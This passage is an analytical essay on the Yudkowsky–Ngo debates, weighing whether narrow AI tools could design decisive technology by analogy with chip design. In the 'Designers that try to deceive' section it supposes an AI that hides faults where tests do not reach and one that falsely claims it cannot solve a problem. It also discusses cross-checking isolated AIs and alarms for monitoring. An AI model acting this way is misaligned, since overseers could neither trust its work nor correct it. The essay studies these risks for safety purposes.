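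A few weeks after the conversations, Ngo added that chess, Go and protein folding had needed far less general AIs than people expected. He thought the same would be true of programming, theorem-proving and many kinds of research. In a comment, Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, before the world ended. He did not expect an AI to design, in that time, molecular machinery that protein factories could build, and said it was no coincidence that only the machinery could have a decisive effect. If he is right, narrow tools do best in the fields that matter least for a pivotal act, but two examples are weak evidence for a general rule.

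### A route that works by reflex

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time and moderated the conversations, shares most of Yudkowsky's pessimism. But according to his colleague Rob Bensinger, if there were a "sphexish" way to build world-saving molecular machines, Soares would make it the top priority and call it the best plan now known. The word comes from *Sphex*, a wasp known for repeating a fixed routine even when doing so is useless. Soares doesn't predict that such a method exists. He counts it among the least unlikely ways for things to turn out well, but puts most of his hope in surprises that nobody has thought of.

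Soares's doubt rests partly on his view, given in notes on the debate, that a good plan is like a laser, with every part pointing the same way. He expected a plan from a shallow system to contain impossible steps and steps that undo one another. He admitted that shallow systems had already gone further than he expected.

Chip tools also undo one another's work, and engineers use timing reports to bring the pieces back into line. The whole organisation therefore makes the finished chip coherent. Soares anticipated something like this, writing that a loop of people and AI that keeps revising its plans is still a plan in his sense and steers towards a target insofar as it works. This is an objection to the arrangement if the AI makes the choices that people can't follow, but not if people choose the target and notice when the loop drifts away from it.

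Soares also gave an example of how a tool can be optimized for the wrong thing. Suppose a program that predicts the positions of an enzyme's atoms is scored by its average squared error. The enzyme has 5,000 atoms, but only the 50 where the reaction happens matter to the engineer. A model that is off by 1 unit everywhere scores 1. A model that is off by 3 units for the important 50 and by 0.9 for the rest scores about 0.89, which is better, even though its error on the important atoms is three times as large. Average squared error is therefore a poor proxy, and a molecular designer would need a second measure as good as the chip designer's timing analysis.

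### Separate services

Drexler's AI services are one way to avoid relying on a single all-purpose designer. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and information, and people would order what they needed from many suppliers. In his 2019 report, Drexler also suggested that people could put the same question to several AI systems with different designs and training, keep the systems from communicating, and compare their answers. A system trying to mislead its users would then have to guess what false answer the others would give.

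Soares has replied to similar proposals for building a capable system out of limited, obedient parts. He expects that such parts won't add up to something very capable, and that if they do, the whole won't inherit the parts' obedience. Chip design is a counterexample to the first point in one field, though people did most of the combining. Spectre gives some support to the second, because every block did what its specification required but the processor as a whole leaked secrets. A leak is very different from a hostile goal, so this shows only that engineers can't assume the whole is safe because its parts are.

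Gwern's argument that tools lose to faster agents applies to separate services as well. Companies in a hurry might choose a single system that combines all the steps and accept the danger.

### Designers that try to deceive

The checks in chip design guard against mistakes. When a bug makes a synthesis program lose a carry, nobody has deliberately placed the error where engineers won't look. Suppose a test covers 99% of the situations a circuit can meet. If a fault affects one situation at random, the test finds it 99 times out of 100, but a designer who knows what the test covers can put the fault in the remaining 1% and pass every time.

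Chip engineers have some experience with hostile designers. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan showed how an attacker at the factory could add one tiny component to a processor after all the design checks. The component stores a little charge each time a program makes a particular wire switch, and once full, it gives the program control of the machine. Ordinary tests are unlikely to make the wire switch often enough to reveal the attack.

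Proof does better than testing because an equivalence checker that covers every input would catch a wrong output that a hostile synthesis program had hidden behind a rare one. The program could still exploit anything the specification left out, as Spectre did. Molecular designers rely mostly on tests, and a protein that behaves well in a test tube might fold differently at an untested temperature or acidity.

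A stronger answer is that narrow tools can't deceive anyone, because they have no model of people. Yudkowsky wanted something similar. He guessed that the first workable approach would consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it didn't need. He has since written that he would rather have one AI that thinks only about molecular machines, with an alarm if it starts to reason about minds, than a group of AIs that watch one another for lies, because those AIs would have to be good at understanding deception. He still expected the plan he preferred to fail.

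This answer weakens as general language models, which are trained on a great deal of writing about people, take over design work. They have begun to do so with chips. Checks can also reject a bad design, but they can't make an unwilling AI produce a good one. If the AI claims that it can't solve the problem, people who couldn't solve it either have no easy way to tell whether that is true.

### Effects that nobody checked for

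Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) began replacing poisonous and flammable gases in refrigerators around 1930. They passed their makers' tests for flammability and toxicity, but nobody had asked whether they would damage the ozone layer. In 1974, two chemists worked out that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there.

A chip is less exposed to this danger because it sits in a package and affects the world mainly through its pins, while machines in the open air would interact directly with their surroundings. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky said his GPU-burning machines would need a great deal of alignment work for this reason.

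Designers can reduce the risk by keeping the product in a sealed laboratory, or by making one that can't copy itself. They can then learn from failures, as chip companies do with their first chips. But containment also limits what the product can do. A machine that works only in a sealed room can't stop a rival group in another country, although it might make something that could, such as a better brain scanner.

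Even a product that behaves exactly as expected could be harmful if someone misuses it. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it gives people and the easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI goes rogue. The same reasoning applies to narrow tools used together. If a few dozen engineers could use them to build machines that destroy every GPU, another few dozen could use them to build machines that destroy something else.

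### One success among many attempts

Chips may also be a misleading example because people chose them for their success. Drug development has been less successful, and it is closer to designing molecular machines. Researchers have had ever better tools, including machines that test thousands of compounds a day and programs that fit molecules to their targets. Yet between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, after inflation, halved about every nine years. Over much of the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years.

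One success proves that the arrangement can work, so the first two premises don't depend on how many fields failed. The third does, because it is the claim that whatever made chips possible is present elsewhere. Counting successes is a weak test of that claim because the fields differ in many ways at once. A more useful test is whether the six conditions predict the results, and they do so fairly well for drugs. Researchers can make a compound and measure whether it binds its target, but they have no cheap, accurate simulation of a human body, and most candidates fail when they reach people. Whitney explains that chips divide so easily into blocks because they process signals and use little power, which also gives some reason to expect less from machines that have to move and push things.

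A group can apply the precedent by finding the parts of a problem that meet the conditions, such as designing a binder, and giving those to narrow tools. The remaining parts would still need the slow methods people use now.

### Complex and decisive are different things

The four-premise argument needs a design that would end the acute risk period, and a design can be extremely complex without doing that. In his exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that if a rock could save the world, "I can build you a very safe rock". The examples below show how different complexity is from the ability to end that period.

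| Possible product | Could people and narrow tools design it? | Would it end the acute risk period? |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI processor | Yes | No, it would speed up rivals |
| A self-assembling vaccine particle | Yes | No |
| Devices that monitor AI chips | Probably | Only if governments enforced their use nearly everywhere |
| Software copies of human minds | Nobody knows | Perhaps, if they worked fast enough |
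| Machines that destroy GPUs everywhere | Nobody knows | Perhaps, at enormous risk |

Ngo offered two candidates of his own, neither of them mainly an engineering project. The first was to monitor every advanced AI project closely enough for the United States and China to work together without either fearing that the other was racing in secret. The second was to produce arguments or demonstrations so convincing that world leaders would hold back progress. Yudkowsky replied that monitoring strong enough to work was politically impossible, and that weaker monitoring would fail once the knowledge spread. He also asked why people weren't already doing it if it was possible, since the AI contributed so little. He called persuasion on that scale superhuman manipulation, and about the worst subject in which to trust an AI.

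His first reply is partly a forecast about politics, on which neither he nor Ngo claimed much expertise. Better tools might make monitoring cheaper or less intrusive, which could change what governments accept. His second reply applies better to arguments than to demonstrations. If people use a narrow tool to show that an AI system is dangerous, others can repeat the test, so nobody has to rely on the tool's ability to persuade.

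The chip industry came up again in comments on Ngo's later essay, this time as a way to control AI. The researcher Carl Shulman said that the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, which runs through the Dutch company ASML. Each of its newest machines for printing chips has over 100,000 parts. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if aliens seized the company. Shulman guessed that the rest of the world could rebuild the capacity of ASML and its suppliers in ten years but not in two, and Yudkowsky found that reasonable.

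Chipmaking depends on decades of accumulated skill, which makes both the precedent and the supply chain difficult to copy. A group of governments that controlled the supply chain could delay everyone else without any new invention. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He thought a lock on AI chips might then take an international effort on the scale of the First World War instead of the Second. He worried that the lock would not last if other countries built their own supply chains, even less advanced ones, and that stopping them could mean threatening former allies with missiles.
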